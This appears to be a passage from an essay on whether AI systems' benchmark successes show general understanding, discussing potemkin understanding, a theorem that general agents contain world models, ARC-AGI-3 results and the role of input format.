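Nobody can test a system on everything in a domain, so even the first step relies on an inference from a sample. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when this inference is sound. A few questions are enough to test whether a student understands haiku, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and write faulty haiku.

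Mancoridis and colleagues write f for how a person or model sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and f* for the correct way to sort them. A set of questions is a *keystone* if any person who answers all of them correctly must have f = f*. These questions are a valid test for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. When a model answers the keystone questions correctly but f ≠ f*, they say it has "potemkin understanding", after the villages said to have been only façades.

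To look for such cases, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. After a correct definition, the average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. The researchers scaled the classification figure so that 1 means guessing, which means 0.55 corresponds to about 28 per cent wrong answers. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

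In another test, a model wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether its own example was correct. On a scale where 0 is complete agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 still had failure rates of 0.39 to 0.52 when applying concepts it had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1's errors look more like they come from a consistent, mistaken idea.

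The study's weakest point is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these errors, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium without being able to find one in a new game. The researchers partly address this by also requiring several correct uses before they credit a model with understanding, but later answers were only modestly better under this stricter test. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

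ChatGPT showed the same gap in chess when it stated a rule correctly and then broke it. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because players only have to use the rules, not state them.

### Does success require a model?

Some kinds of success clearly don't show general understanding. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made. The winning entry in a competition before the launch used a network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. It completed 18 levels, largely by trying such actions until something worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, and it never recovered from that mistake.

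Success is harder to explain by memory, search or luck when the tasks are varied and the system wastes few actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn this idea into a theorem. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to a particular next state. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can estimate P with an error of no more than

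√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose that a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. We let the agent choose between two goals, that the door opens on at most k of the next ten pulls or that it opens on more than k. The agent has to show by its first action which goal it is pursuing. When k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65 per cent chance of success. When k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 per cent chance. We can infer from where the agent switches that the door opens on about seven pulls in ten.

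Longer goals give better estimates. If P is one half and the agent is perfect, the maximum error is 0.22 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one, the maximum error for n = 101 rises to 0.10. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

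The theorem doesn't cover ARC-AGI-3. It assumes that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other, but the games can have hidden states and don't let players return to completed levels. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that an agent sees only in part. A larger problem is that the theorem requires the agent to be competent at a whole family of goals. The player's only goal in a game is to win, and a player who wins every level may still be unable to produce some other arrangement on request.

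It also doesn't apply to every kind of success. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Even with longer goals, an imperfect agent doesn't have to learn about very rare events.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about the environment. A vast look-up table listing the right action for every history and goal would contain the same information. Richens and colleagues state that they haven't proved that an agent uses its world model to plan, or established what it knows in any deeper sense. The theorem therefore supports a weaker version of the argument's second step, which is that competence at many long goals requires information about how the domain works.

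Astra's notes are more direct evidence of a model it might use. In one game, it recorded the current lengths of several coloured mechanisms and planned to "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs to simulate a maze with moving guards and compared its predictions with what happened. These models are written as text or code, so researchers wouldn't need a probe to read them. To test whether Astra relies on its notes, they could change the player's recorded position and see whether the next moves fit the false position. This would be similar to editing the board inside Othello-GPT.

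### Success in many domains

When developers have trained a system on ten domains separately, its success in all ten is little evidence that it can model an eleventh that they neglected. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate work where their training covered the subject and a computer could check their answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, so even a near-perfect score on FrontierMath is weak evidence about subjects that don't meet them. Kreinin and Marcus make the opposite leap, from failures at chess to the limits of language models in general.

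Success in unfamiliar domains is much better evidence, because it shows what a system can do without specific training. But ARC Prize notes that the games in ARC-AGI-3 share fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes Astra's result as effectively human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

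### Human failures, awkward formats and degrees of understanding

People also have patchy models of the world. As many as eight of the ten testers may have failed at some of the games in ARC-AGI-3, and we wouldn't conclude that those eight lacked general understanding. Isolated failures can't show that a language model lacks it either. This reply works less well against Mancoridis and colleagues, because their argument is about an unusual combination of successes and failures. We could test a control group to find out whether people show the same combination.

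A failure may also come from the input format or from too little reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's standard score depended heavily on how much it reasoned. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested the effect of format by rebuilding the logic of five public games as short strings of text. In these versions, people lost their advantage of needing fewer steps than the models, although some puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly.

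Researchers disagree about how much the grids matter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that perception is not the limit, because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1 per cent on one game with a suitable harness. That shows the model could read the grids in that game, but the format may still have mattered in others.

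A system that succeeds only in a favourable format has a less general ability than one that succeeds in many formats. The more often we have to explain failures by the format, the weaker the case for *general* understanding. Lack of effort can't explain every failure, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, misapplied concepts about as often as the other models.

If understanding comes in degrees and differs between domains, the argument's conclusion has to change. A system could understand chess well, tax law a little and an unfamiliar machine hardly at all. This fits with what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect, that general-purpose systems have only local world models. We would then ask in how many domains a system succeeds, how reliably, and with how much help, rather than whether it understands the world.

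### A model, the ability to build one, and understanding

A system can have a model of one domain without being able to build a model of another. Othello-GPT represents the board well, but it would have to be retrained to play anything else. Astra starts a new game without a model of it, but can usually build one good enough to win. Probes and interventions can reveal an existing model, but the ability to build new ones has to be tested in new domains. Astra's scores are strong evidence of this ability in small games with fixed rules, even if the ability came from practice on similar games. They don't establish how far it extends to domains with changing rules and no clear way to win.

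People often mean more by understanding than success at a task. One view is that someone who understands a concept can explain it, recognise it and use it, all on the basis of the same idea. Behaviour is good evidence for or against understanding in this sense, and Mancoridis and colleagues' consistency test measures part of it. Others think that understanding requires conscious experience. Two systems could then behave identically although only one understood, and we couldn't tell which from their test scores. Defenders of language models can reply that we judge other people by their behaviour too. But we also know that other people have brains and lives much like our own, so we have a reason to attribute understanding to them that doesn't apply to a language model.
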